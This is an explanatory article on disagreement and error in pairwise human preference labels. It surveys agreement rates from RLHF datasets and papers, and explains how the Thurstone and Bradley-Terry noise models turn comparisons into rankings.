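# Disagreement and error in pairwise human labels: what they do to a ranking, and which noise models handle them

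## What does a pairwise label record, and how do labels become a ranking?

A pairwise label records one person's judgement of which of two items is better. Researchers collect thousands of such labels, on essays, photographs, search results or chatbot answers, and combine them into a single order from best to worst. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone published a statistical theory of this method in 1927, the mathematician Ernst Zermelo devised another for chess tournaments in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at Zermelo's model again in 1952. More recently, the method has become a common way to rank and train AI systems. The people who compare the items (labellers, though many papers call them annotators or raters) often contradict one another, and how far a ranking built from their labels can be trusted depends a good deal on why they disagree.

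### Why compare instead of grade?

Labelers could instead grade each item from 0 to 100. A grade carries far more information than a comparison, which has only two possible outcomes. Two grades can also be turned into a comparison by checking which is higher, so grading might seem to be always at least as good as comparing.

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested that argument on seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs. Each task went to 100 people, who were randomly assigned to give numbers or compare pairs. The researchers then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted the errors in both sets. Direct comparison produced fewer errors and took less time on all seven tasks. When people judged distances between cities, 46% of the converted comparisons were wrong, compared with 17% of the direct ones,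 and the median time was 305 seconds for scoring and 84 for comparing. The advantage in errors was much smaller for advertising taglines (31% against 29%), where no correct answer exists and "error" meant disagreement between labellers. Direct comparison probably did better because people do not compare two things by grading each and subtracting. Markers also differ in calibration, so one may give a 7 where another gives a 5, and a marker's standards can drift over an afternoon.

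A better-controlled experiment had a similar result. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 experts both grade and compare the same 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts to each of three genres. Agreement between the experts' rankings, measured by a coefficient from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for rankings based on comparisons and 0.697 for those based on grades. There were far more comparisons than grades (45,900 against 3,750), but agreement was still higher for comparisons when the researchers equalised the numbers. Grades were still useful because comparisons cannot show whether the best painting in a set is any good. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the paintings on whose grades the experts agreed to place the ranking on a five-point scale.

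### From a table of labels to win probabilities

The simplest table of pairwise labels has one row per judgement, with the two items, the labeller and the choice. Some tables also allow ties or record how strong the preference was. One example is MultiPref, a dataset that Jha (2026) reanalysed in *Whose Gold?*. It holds 10,461 comparisons between answers from six AI models, and two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each comparison on a five-point scale. Few datasets are this detailed. Many have only one labeller per item or don't identify the labeller, so nobody can check whether the disagreement came from particular people.

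Statisticians assume that a matrix of win probabilities underlies the table. Its entry p(i, j) is the probability that a randomly drawn labeller prefers item i to item j. If every comparison has one winner, then p(i, j) + p(j, i) = 1, and by convention p(i, i) = 1/2. A set of n items therefore has n(n−1)/2 separate win probabilities, or 15 for six items and 4,950 for a hundred. The labels give only rough estimates of these probabilities. If 40 people compare two items and 28 choose the first, the estimated win probability is 0.7, with a standard error of about 0.07.

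Most pairs in a large set may have no labels. A full ranking is still possible as long as some chain of comparisons links every item to every other, which *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes as a necessary condition. If half the items are never compared with the other half, the labels give no evidence about which half is better.

There are two broad ways to get from the matrix to an order. One is to adopt a noise model, an assumption about how win probabilities depend on the items and the labellers. The Thurstone and Bradley-Terry models, for instance, give each item a score and let the win probability rise with the gap between two scores, so that n−1 numbers stand in for the whole matrix. The other way is to count wins. An item's Borda score is its average win probability against the other items, and if labellers compare every pair equally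 often, the share of comparisons that an item wins is an estimate of it. (The name comes from a voting rule. Shah and Wainwright (2015), in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, call the same procedure Copeland counting.)

### Four reasons why labels conflict

Suppose someone asks a chatbot why their bread does not rise. Answer 1 correctly names old yeast and a cold kitchen as the likely causes, in three sentences. Answer 2 gives the same causes in five friendly, confident paragraphs and explains how yeast works, but it also says that extra salt will feed the yeast, when salt actually slows it down. Several labellers then say which answer is better.

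One of them reads both answers carefully, vaguely remembers that salt does something useful in dough, and picks Answer 2, though on reflection she would have picked Answer 1. This is a *misjudgement*, an error that becomes rarer as the gap between the items grows. If Answer 2 had advised her to leave out the yeast, she would almost certainly have noticed the mistake.

Another labeller decides for Answer 1 and clicks the wrong button. Such a *slip* is equally likely whatever the gap between the answers, even if Answer 2 is gibberish. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and game-playing programs on human comparisons. They allowed for slips by assuming, rather than measuring, that labellers answer at random 10% of the time, however large the difference between the two items. Half of all random answers are right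 by luck, so under this assumption the error rate is at least 5%.

A third possibility is that most labellers never check the remark about salt. They take length and an assured tone as signs that the writer knows the subject, so they err in the same direction, which is called a *shared bias*. In the experiments in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), people preferred more assertive versions of a text, and their overall preference scores gave too little weight to factual errors. On length, *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an estimate that a rule of favouring longer answers reproduces 57.1% of the human labels from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare AI models, compared with 50% for random guessing. The figure alone does not show that labellers erred, because the longer answer is sometimes better. Favouring it is a bias only where careful judgement would have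 chosen the shorter one.

Finally, a labeller may notice the mistake about salt and still choose Answer 2. He is new to baking and prefers a full explanation with one flaw to three dry sentences, while an experienced baker prefers the three sentences. Both report what they want correctly, and their labels conflict because of a *difference in preference*. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) traced many disagreements over chatbot answers to such causes: requests open to more than one reading, tastes in format and style, and differing views of when a chatbot should refuse. Vague instructions can have the same effect. If the guidelines do not say whether accuracy or helpfulness counts for more, two labellers may correctly answer two different questions. This looks just like a difference in preference in the table of labels, but *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) lists it separately, as ambiguity,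 because the remedy is to rewrite the instructions rather than retrain the labellers.

Extra labels help with only some of this. When mistakes are infrequent and independent, labellers seldom make them on the same item, and *In Search of Ambiguity* (2021) notes that even a simple majority vote then removes most of them. If each of five labellers has a one-in-five chance of error, the majority is wrong about 6% of the time. When labellers share a bias, extra labels only make the wrong result look more certain. If 60% of labellers wrongly prefer Answer 2, the majority among five picks it 68% of the time, and the majority among 101 picks it about 98% of the time. When people want different things, more labels measure the split more exactly, but there may be no single correct answer.

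The matrix also doesn't show which of these is the cause. A win probability of 0.6 can arise because everyone finds the pair hard and picks the first item six times in ten, or because 60% of people always pick the first item and 40% never do. Differing opinions, low confidence and careless work are hard to tell apart using only the choice, so *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) describes an attempt to get more evidence by tracking labellers' mouse movements as they read.

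### What "the right ranking" can mean

"The right ranking" can mean any of four orders. The first is the order of true quality, which exists where some fact settles the matter, as with the areas of circles. The second is the majority order, which places each item above all those it beats more than half the time. This order may not exist, because A may beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. The third is the order by Borda score. The fourth is the order by average benefit, which one would get by measuring how much good each item does each person and taking the mean.

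When labellers want the same thing and err at random, the four normally coincide. If the better of any two items has the higher win probability against every opponent, it also has the higher Borda score. The majority order is the same too, because the opponents include the worse item itself, so the better item's chance of beating the worse one must exceed the worse item's chance against itself, which is 1/2 by convention. Shah and Wainwright point out that any model in which win probability rises with the score gap meets this condition. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that ranking by Borda score also gives the order of average benefit if the benefit a person perceives from an item equals the item's average plus a random deviation, and the deviations are independent and follow the same distribution for every item (with a mild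 condition on its shape).

A shared bias can make the majority order and the Borda order both differ from the order of true quality while they still match each other. Differences in preference can make the other three orders differ even if nobody makes a mistake. Suppose 100 people rank four birthday cake recipes, and recipe A contains almonds. Sixty people rank the recipes A, B, C, D. The other forty are allergic to almonds and rank them B, C, D, A. The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the row's recipe to the column's.

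| | A | B | C | D | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.47 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.13 |

Recipe A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so the majority order is A, B, C, D. The Borda order is B, A, C, D. To calculate average benefit, suppose the sixty value A, B, C and D at 4, 3, 2 and 1, while the forty value them at 0, 10, 9 and 8. The averages are 2.4 for A, 5.8 for B, 4.8 for C and 3.8 for D, so the order is B, C, D, A.

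Suppose instead that the forty have no allergy and just find almonds a little dull, so that they value B, C, D and A at 4, 3, 2 and 1. Every label stays the same, but the order by average benefit becomes B, A, C, D. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that uses only comparisons, however many, can always recover the order of average benefit. In their example, a chatbot advises on college admissions, and most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on these users' labels makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which spares the majority a small annoyance but does poorer students much greater harm. Average benefit is not necessarily the better target, though, because it can let whoever has the most extreme preferences determine the ranking, which the same paper calls potentially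 quite dangerous.

The usual measure of the difference between two rankings is the Kendall distance, the number of pairs they put in opposite order. The majority order A, B, C, D and the Borda order B, A, C, D disagree only about A and B, so their distance is 1. The distance between A, B, C, D and the allergy order B, C, D, A is 3, because A has dropped below the other three recipes. Four items form six pairs, so the distance can range from 0 to 6, which is a complete reversal. Many papers report a related number, Kendall's tau, which equals 1 minus twice the share of pairs in opposite order. Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones, and 0 for the two rankings at distance 3. Both measures treat all pairs alike, so swapping two neighbours of nearly equal quality changes them as much as swapping two of very different quality.

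### Learning from human feedback

Pairwise labels are also used to train AI systems through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Christiano and colleagues gave much of its modern form. The system produces pairs of outputs, and people say which output in each pair is better. A second network, the reward model, learns from these labels to score outputs, so that those people preferred tend to score higher. The system then learns by trial and error to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly, and people label new pairs as it changes. In the 2017 experiments, the outputs were clips of a second or two from simulated robots and Atari games, and about 900 labels, which took less than an hour to collect, were enough to teach a one-legged robot to do backflips. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons mainly because people were much more consistent at comparing clips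 than at scoring them. Developers of chatbots later applied the same steps to written answers. Fang and colleagues contrast this with ranking AI models, where the items are the models and each has one score. A reward model must score any answer to any prompt, so it has to extrapolate from the labels, including mistaken ones, to answers that no labeller has compared.

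## How often do labellers disagree, and how much of that is error?

When two people compare the same pair of chatbot answers, they typically pick the same one between 60% and 80% of the time. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time, so these figures show less agreement than they seem to. They are hard to compare across studies, which pair different kinds of people and treat ties differently.

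### Measured agreement, 2019 to 2026

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), OpenAI researchers choosing the best of four texts agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They agreed less often with the contractors they had hired as labellers, 46% of the time on summaries and 38% when judging a text's sentiment.

A later OpenAI paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), gives more detailed figures for people comparing two summaries of a Reddit post, excluding cases where someone was indifferent. Hired labellers agreed with each other 72% of the time and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, so the labellers were not obviously worse. Agreement varied more with the difficulty of the pair. Researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest pairs, in which both summaries came from the same model, and on about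 80% of the easiest, in which a person had written one of them. Agreement was similar for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the labellers who produced its training data agreed 72.6% of the time, while a second group, who had not taken the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's researchers checked their crowdworkers' choices on about 320 pairs and agreed with about 63% of them, even after excluding comparisons in which the crowdworker expressed only the weakest preference. They suspected that the sample was unrepresentative, because their reward model was also several per cent less accurate on it than on the full test set.

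Agreement also depends on the question labellers are asked. In the experiments in *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference, but 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when they judged the two separately. Some of the disagreement over the overall preference probably came from labellers weighing helpfulness and safety differently. The student labellers in *RMB* (2024) agreed on 70% of helpfulness judgements and 86% of harmlessness judgements. In *HREF* (2024), which collected four labels for each pair, average agreement was 67.0%, ranging from 59.5% to 74.3% across eleven types of task.

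More recent figures are in the same range or a little above it. Labellers in *TaP* (2025) agreed on close to 80% of 300 pairs, even though they could also call a tie, which usually lowers agreement a good deal. For example, if two people each independently call a tie on a fifth of pairs, and agree 80% of the time when both pick a side, they agree on only 55% of all pairs, counting shared ties as agreement.

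*Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) shows this effect in real labels. Six people judged the same 120 pairs, and the researchers left out one who agreed less with the others, which raises the measured agreement. Among the other five, 63% of disagreements were between a tie and a definite choice. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.47 with ties included. Where both people picked a side, Cohen's kappa, a similar coefficient, averaged 0.68. By comparison, 73% agreement on a two-way choice corresponds to a kappa of 0.46 if people pick each option equally often.

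### What error rate would produce this much disagreement?

Suppose that one answer in every pair is better, and that two labellers each pick the worse one with probability *e*, independently of each other. They agree when both are right, which has probability (1 − *e*)², and when both are wrong, which has probability *e*². The chance of agreement, *A*, is therefore

*A* = (1 − *e*)² + *e*² = 1 − 2*e*(1 − *e*),

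and solving for the error rate gives *e* = (1 − √(2*A* − 1)) / 2. An agreement of 73% implies that each labeller errs about 16% of the time.

How much of the disagreement is error depends heavily on what we assume. If one of the two labellers is always right, as we might hope when a researcher checks a crowdworker's labels, every disagreement is the other's error. If instead labellers disagree only on pairs where neither answer is better, and pick at random there, none of the disagreement is error. The table shows what each assumption implies.

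| Agreement | Error rate if both err equally often | Error rate if one is always right | Share of coin-toss pairs if nobody errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | 25% | 37% | 74% |
| 67% | 21% | 33% | 66% |
| 73% | 16% | 27% | 54% |
| 80% | 11% | 20% | 40% |
| 86% | 8% | 14% | 28% |

Even if both labellers err equally often, the formula underestimates their error rate when some pairs are harder than others. If each labeller errs on 5% of the easy half of the pairs and 33% of the hard half, they agree 73% of the time. The formula then gives an error rate of 16%, but the true average is 19%. Misjudgements are concentrated on close pairs, so the formula underestimates how common they are.

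A shared bias distorts the estimate far more. If nine labellers in ten make the same mistake, two labellers picked at random agree 82% of the time. The formula then gives an error rate of 10%, when the true rate is 90%.

### Asking the same person twice

The formula also fails when people have different preferences. If 70% of labels favour Answer 1, everyone might prefer it and err 30% of the time, or people might be split 70 to 30 and make no errors. Two different people agree 58% of the time in both cases (0.7² + 0.3²), so adding labels from new people can't distinguish the two cases.

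Asking the same people to label the same pair again can show whether a 70/30 split comes from error or from settled preferences. If everyone errs 30% of the time, independently on each label, a person's second label matches their first 58% of the time. If the split comes from settled preferences, the two labels match 100% of the time.

Most real cases will be mixtures, and the argument extends to them. Let each labeller have their own probability *q* of choosing Answer 1, with average *p* across labellers. Two different labellers agree with probability 1 − 2*p*(1 − *p*). One labeller asked twice agrees with themselves with probability 1 − 2*p*(1 − *p*) + 2Var(*q*), where Var(*q*) is the variance of *q* between people. The difference between the two figures therefore measures how far people differ in a stable way. If different people agree 70% of the time and the same person agrees with themselves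 85% of the time, half of the 30% disagreement comes from stable differences. (This assumes that people don't remember their first answer and repeat it.)

Without repeat labels from the same person, it is easy to mistake taste for noise. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, taking the most common of three labels raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, and the researchers took this as a sign that combining labels makes them more reliable. Independent errors would have nearly this effect. If labellers and researchers all err 17% of the time, the expected rise is from 72% to 78%. But the expected rise is the same if nobody errs and, on every pair, 83% of people prefer one summary and 17% prefer the other. In both cases, labels from three people are random draws, and their majority is more likely than a single label to match the more common answer.

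A stable overall result also doesn't show how much of the disagreement is error. *LLMAdBench* (2026) asked people to compare chatbot answers that had advertisements placed in different ways. It repeatedly split the labels into random halves and estimated the preferences from each half. The reliability of the estimates was between 0.966 and 0.975, where 1 is perfect. This is good evidence that a similar group of people would give the same average result, but the disagreement among them could be any mixture of error and taste.

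*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes one of the few direct tests of whether people repeat their own judgements of chatbot answers. Participants compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, one written by a model with access to personal information about them. Ten participants came back after three days and judged 75 of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% where they had first called an answer "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better".

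If each person's preference stayed the same, 68% agreement implies that they picked the answer they liked less about 20% of the time at each sitting. The sample is small, with a margin of error of at least 11 percentage points either way. Participants could also answer "about the same", and if such answers on the second visit counted as disagreement, people reversed their choices less than 32% of the time. Still, these people agreed with themselves no more often than strangers agree with each other in most of the studies above. Each participant judged answers to their own questions, so we can't compare their labels with a second person's, but the result suggests that a good part of ordinary disagreement comes from people being unsure rather than having different settled tastes.

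The opposite pattern appears in a different task. Labellers in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) rated how similar two texts were on a five-point scale. When they rated a pair again after a long delay, with the order of the texts reversed, their ratings changed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average. Yet the correlation between different people's ratings of similarity in meaning was just 0.445. The two statistics are on different scales, but this is roughly what one would expect if people apply different standards consistently.

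Repeat labels from the same person reveal only the errors that person makes inconsistently. A labeller who believes that salt feeds yeast will choose the flawed baking answer every time and look perfectly reliable. A labeller who always reads "helpful" as "informative" while others read it as "supportive" will look reliable too. Discussion may reveal some of these stable mistakes. When the OpenAI researchers discussed pairs of summaries, their agreement rose to about 95%, which suggests that many of their disagreements were oversights, though they may also have persuaded each other to adopt the same taste.

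Labellers' preferences may also drift between sittings. To check for this, the summarisation team included comparisons between one fixed model's summaries and human-written ones in most batches. The average preference stayed fairly constant, but this could happen even if individual labellers drifted in opposite directions.

### What lies behind split pairs?

*Diverging Preferences* is the most detailed attempt to find out why labellers of chatbot answers disagree. The researchers studied MultiPref and HelpSteer2, an NVIDIA dataset in which three to five people scored each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5. They converted the difference between each person's scores for the two answers into a preference. A pair counted as diverging if people preferred different answers, unless all the preferences were slight. 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. Labellers strongly preferred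 opposite answers in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

The researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement. Three of the researchers then classified 50 more pairs from each dataset, with moderate agreement (kappas of 0.59 and 0.58). A pair could have several causes, so the columns below add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
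|---|---|---|
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| What the AI says it is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Mistakes in the answers | 14% | 24% |

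The last row covers mistakes by the AI systems, so it does not give the share of bad labels. Labellers may have overlooked such a mistake, which is an assessment error, or noticed it and disagreed about how much it mattered, which is a difference in preference. The table has no row for careless clicks.

The researchers conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than labellers' errors. The table supports this less strongly than it may seem to, because they inferred the causes by reading the answers, without showing the pairs to the labellers again. They could therefore find plausible reasons for a disagreement but not confirm that any labeller had them in mind. Most pairs of chatbot answers differ in length, for example, so a disagreement caused by a slip could easily be counted in the row for length. The study does show that reasonable grounds for disagreement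 are common, so it is unsafe to treat every minority label as a mistake.

Standard reward models did not reflect this disagreement. On HelpSteer2, a model trained on average scores separated the two answers by 1.57 points when labellers agreed and by 1.34 points when they strongly preferred opposite answers. The researchers also tested whether a small gap between two answers' scores could identify divisive pairs, by measuring the chance that a divisive pair has a smaller gap than a pair on which people agree. Guessing would give 0.5. Bradley-Terry reward models trained on majority labels scored 0.458 on MultiPref and 0.482 on HelpSteer2. Training on every individual label instead did not help much (0.438 and 0.489).

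A reward model that predicts both an average and a spread for each answer did better, with 0.615 and 0.582, and predicted which answer people preferred just as accurately. It learned from the full range of labels, including ties and whether a preference was slight or strong.

AI judges, which are language models that compare answers in place of people, were also about as decisive when people disagreed as when they agreed. On MultiPref, the judge tested named a winner in 73.1% of the pairs on which people agreed and 76.0% of those on which they strongly disagreed. It also often favoured one type of answer consistently. When people were split between an answer that complied with a request and one that refused, the judge chose the compliant answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. An AI developer who chose a cautious policy would lose points on such a test, even though many human labellers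 would have preferred the refusals.

### Labels with no preference behind them

A labeller who answers the same question differently the second time may not have made a mistake either time. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often have no preference to report. They cite a 1964 study by Philip Converse, who found that on several political issues, people's answers to the same question months apart were only weakly related. Ghafouri and colleagues sort labels into four types: non-attitudes, which people give without having any opinion; constructed preferences, which they form on the spot from whatever comes to mind; measurement artefacts, which result from problems such as misreading the task; and genuine preferences.

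Their first dataset was PRISM, in which people scored chatbot answers from 0 to 100. Among 683 cases where the same person had scored two nearly identical exchanges, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 136, or 20%. Of those 136, 44 were exact repeats, and the researchers classified these as 25 non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, 4 artefacts and 1 genuine but unsettled preference. One person scored a chatbot's routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The 44 cases don't measure how often people contradict themselves, because the researchers selected them for their large differences. The classification also depends on the researchers' own view of which topics people could plausibly have preferences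 about.

The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful chatbot requests are. When the same person rated two requests that meant the same thing in different words, the ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100 in 17% of cases. More consistent people rated requests as more harmful, by 13 points on average. Filtering out the most inconsistent people reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests.

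Ghafouri and colleagues take this to mean that inconsistency is biased towards leniency and won't average out. They may be right, but the scale could produce some of the same pattern, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 will look consistent however little attention they pay. The researchers leave open whether filtering people this way would improve a reward model.

It isn't clear how much of this carries over to pairwise labels. If someone's standards drift, both scores can change while their preferred answer stays the same. The advantage of comparisons that Zhao and colleagues found among art experts also held in 14 of 15 combinations of genre and aesthetic quality. The rates from PRISM and PluriHarms are therefore probably too high for comparisons of clearly different answers. A comparison of two almost equally good replies to "Hello" may be no more stable than a rating.

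A noise model that gives each labeller a single error rate treats non-attitudes and constructed preferences alike. Ghafouri and colleagues think richer noise models of this kind would blur an important difference. A non-attitude contains no information about what someone values, so they would drop it or give it less weight. A constructed preference contains some, so they would try to ask the question better.

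### Do published noise rates measure human error?

Some papers give a single noise rate for a whole dataset. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates a rate of 38.97% for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and 47.77% for SHP, which infers preferences from Reddit votes. Its estimates for UltraFeedback (6.09%), HelpSteer (3.58%) and PKU-SafeRLHF (1.44%) are far lower.

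Pan and colleagues got these numbers without having anyone judge the answers again. They used Cleanlab, a program that compares each label with a statistical model's predictions and flags labels to which the model gives a low probability. The noise rate is the share of samples flagged. A flag may point to a human error, but the model may also be wrong, or the label may reflect an unusual taste.

HH-RLHF has a further problem. Pan and colleagues train models that score one answer at a time, but the dataset contains only choices between two answers. Anthropic's paper lists about 162,000 comparisons, and Pan and colleagues count 321,600 samples, nearly twice as many, so they probably treated each answer as a separate sample and labelled chosen answers good and rejected answers bad. A decent answer that lost to an excellent one would then count as bad, and the program might well flag it even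 though the labeller had chosen correctly. The other figures fit this explanation, since the three datasets with low rates all come with a score or grade for each answer, so no comparisons had to be split.

The low rates are no better as measures of human error. If most labellers share a bias, the statistical model learns it from their labels and does not count the biased labels as errors. UltraFeedback's scores come from GPT-4, so its rate does not measure human error at all. HelpSteer's rate is 3.58%, but labellers split on 24% of pairs in its successor, HelpSteer2, so the low rate does not mean that they nearly always agree on such material. Pan and colleagues nevertheless treat the three low-rate datasets as clean, and flip some of the labels to test their training method.

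A second careful judgement of a random sample would come closer to measuring human error. In one attempt at this for HH-RLHF, Anthropic researchers checked 320 pairs and agreed with the crowdworkers on 63% of them. This implies that the crowdworkers erred 25% of the time if the researchers erred equally often, and 37% if the researchers were always right. Both figures assume that the two groups wanted the same thing from a chatbot.

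## What do the Thurstone and Bradley-Terry models assume about error?

Both models assume that an item makes a slightly different impression each time someone looks at it, so the worse of two items sometimes makes the better impression. This happens often when the items are close in quality and almost never when they are far apart. Such misjudgements are the only errors in either model. The models differ in the shape of the distribution they assume for these fluctuations, but that difference matters much less than the assumptions they share.

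### Thurstone's normal fluctuations

A teacher who compares the same two handwriting samples on several days won't always choose the same one. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, Thurstone inferred from such inconsistency that a sample's apparent quality varies from one judgment to the next. It varies around a typical value, which is the sample's score.

Call the scores of samples A and B s(A) and s(B), and their fluctuations on one occasion e(A) and e(B). The teacher reports the larger impression, so she chooses A if

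s(A) + e(A) > s(B) + e(B),

or, rearranged, if e(B) − e(A) < s(A) − s(B). When the fluctuations are normal, so is their difference. Its mean is zero and its variance is σ(A)² + σ(B)² − 2rσ(A)σ(B), where σ is the standard deviation of a sample's fluctuations (its spread) and r is the correlation between the two. The win probability is therefore

p(A, B) = Φ( [s(A) − s(B)] / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)² − 2rσ(A)σ(B)) ),

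where Φ is the normal distribution function. Plotted against the gap, it gives an S-shaped "probit" curve that passes through 1/2 when the gap is zero.

This full version has more unknowns than any set of labels can determine, because each pair supplies one win probability but adds its own unknown correlation. Thurstone therefore listed five cases. Case I keeps the correlation constant across pairs, which makes the model solvable for five or more items. Case III sets it to zero, so the impression of one sample doesn't influence the impression of the other. Thurstone saw two ways the zero-correlation assumption could fail. A teacher in a generous mood sees more merit in both samples, which makes the correlation positive. There can also be a contrast effect, where an unusually fine sample makes its neighbour look worse, which makes the correlation negative. He thought the contrast effect was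 slight for complex things such as handwriting.

Case V also gives every item the same spread, so that

p(A, B) = Φ( [s(A) − s(B)] / σ√2 ).

A gap of one σ then means A wins 76% of the time, and a gap of two σ means 92%. Thurstone recommended Case V only for rough measurement, and expected Case IV, which allows slightly unequal spreads, to be the most useful. But Case V became the most widely applied, according to *Generalized Thurstone Models for Ranking* (Yellott, 1980). People usually mean Case V when they say "the Thurstone model".

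Case V's assumption of equal spreads can distort the distances between items. Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences* describes three specimens whose spreads grow by half at each step. B is better than A by one of A's standard deviations, and C is better than B by one of B's. Judges choose B over A 71% of the time and C over B equally often, so Case V places the three at equal intervals, although the second gap is one and a half times the first. Comparing C with A directly would barely reveal the mistake, since judges would choose C about 85% of the time and Case V predicts 87%.

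Larger differences in spread can change the order. Suppose three items have scores of 2, 1.5 and 0, and spreads of 4, 1 and 1. The first item has the highest score, and it beats the second 55% of the time and the third 69%. But the second beats the third 86% of the time, so it has a higher average win probability than the first (65% against 62%). A Case V fit would rank the second item highest. Thurstone's *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli* gives a criterion for deciding when a dataset needs Case III instead.

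All this concerns one person who judges each pair many times. In most label tables, many people judge each pair once. Thurstone extended the law to groups in Case II by assuming that different people's impressions are also normally distributed. He considered this assumption safe unless the group divides into camps that favour or dislike certain features of the items. That is a demanding condition, and his own *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* applied Case V to a group of people on a subject where one would expect such camps.

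### Two derivations of Bradley-Terry

The Bradley-Terry model gives each item a positive strength π, equal to e raised to the power of its score, and sets

p(A, B) = π(A) / (π(A) + π(B)).

Dividing the numerator and denominator by π(A) turns this into 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B))), the logistic function of the gap. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects about two dozen ways to arrive at the model.

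One derivation of the Bradley-Terry model keeps Thurstone's set-up but changes the distribution. Suppose an item's overall impression comes from a large number of small stimuli. If the impression is their average, it is roughly normal, which leads to Thurstone's model. If the strongest stimulus alone determines the impression, then for many kinds of stimuli it follows a Gumbel distribution, a bell curve with a longer upper tail. In suitable units, the chance that A's impression falls below x is then exp(−π(A)e^−x).

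A wins when B's impression falls below A's, wherever A's happens to be. So we multiply the density of A's impression at x by the chance that B's is below x, and add up over all x:

p(A, B) = ∫ π(A) e^−x exp(−π(A)e^−x) exp(−π(B)e^−x) dx.

Substituting u = e^−x gives

p(A, B) = π(A) ∫ exp(−[π(A) + π(B)]u) du, with u running from 0 to infinity,

and this integral equals π(A) / (π(A) + π(B)).

Pairwise labels can't confirm this story, because they depend only on how the difference between two fluctuations is distributed. Yellott shows that many different distributions of impressions produce the same distribution of differences. For instance, every win probability would be the same if the weakest stimulus determined the impression instead of the strongest.

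The Bradley-Terry formula can also be derived without assuming hidden impressions, from an axiom that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. Under the axiom, the chance of choosing an item from a short menu is its chance on the full menu divided by the combined full-menu chances of everything on the short one. Suppose diners choose soup 50% of the time, salad 30% and pasta 20%. If the pasta runs out, they should choose soup 50/80 of the time, or 62.5%. For a menu of two items, the axiom gives the Bradley-Terry formula, with the full-menu chances as the strengths.

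Fang and colleagues note that critics find the axiom too restrictive, and mention the well-known red bus, blue bus problem. A commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus half the time. The bus company adds an otherwise identical blue bus. If she likes the buses equally, the axiom implies that she will drive only a third of the time, but presumably she would still drive half the time.

This objection is less serious for pairwise labels, because each choice is between only two items. For pairs, the axiom only requires that odds multiply. If A beats B by odds of 2 to 1, and B beats C by 3 to 1, then A must beat C by 6 to 1, or 86% of the time. Thurstone's model instead adds the corresponding points on the normal curve, which gives 87%.

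### Expected wins equal observed wins

To fit the Bradley-Terry model, we look for the scores that make the observed labels most probable. Let c(i, j) be the number of times i beat j, and m(i, j) the number of times labellers compared them. If the labels are independent, their likelihood is the product, over all pairs, of

p(i, j)^c(i, j) × p(j, i)^c(j, i).

Now take logarithms. Each win of i over j contributes s(i) − log(e^s(i) + e^s(j)), and the second term is the same whoever wins. The log-likelihood is therefore

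Σ w(i) s(i) − Σ m(i, j) log(e^s(i) + e^s(j)),

where w(i) is item i's total number of wins, the first sum runs over items and the second over pairs. The results of the comparisons appear only in the totals w(i). In statistical terms, total wins are a *sufficient statistic*: once we know them, and how often each pair met, knowing who beat whom cannot change the fitted scores.

Setting the derivative with respect to s(i) to zero gives

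w(i) = Σ m(i, j) p(i, j), summed over i's opponents j.

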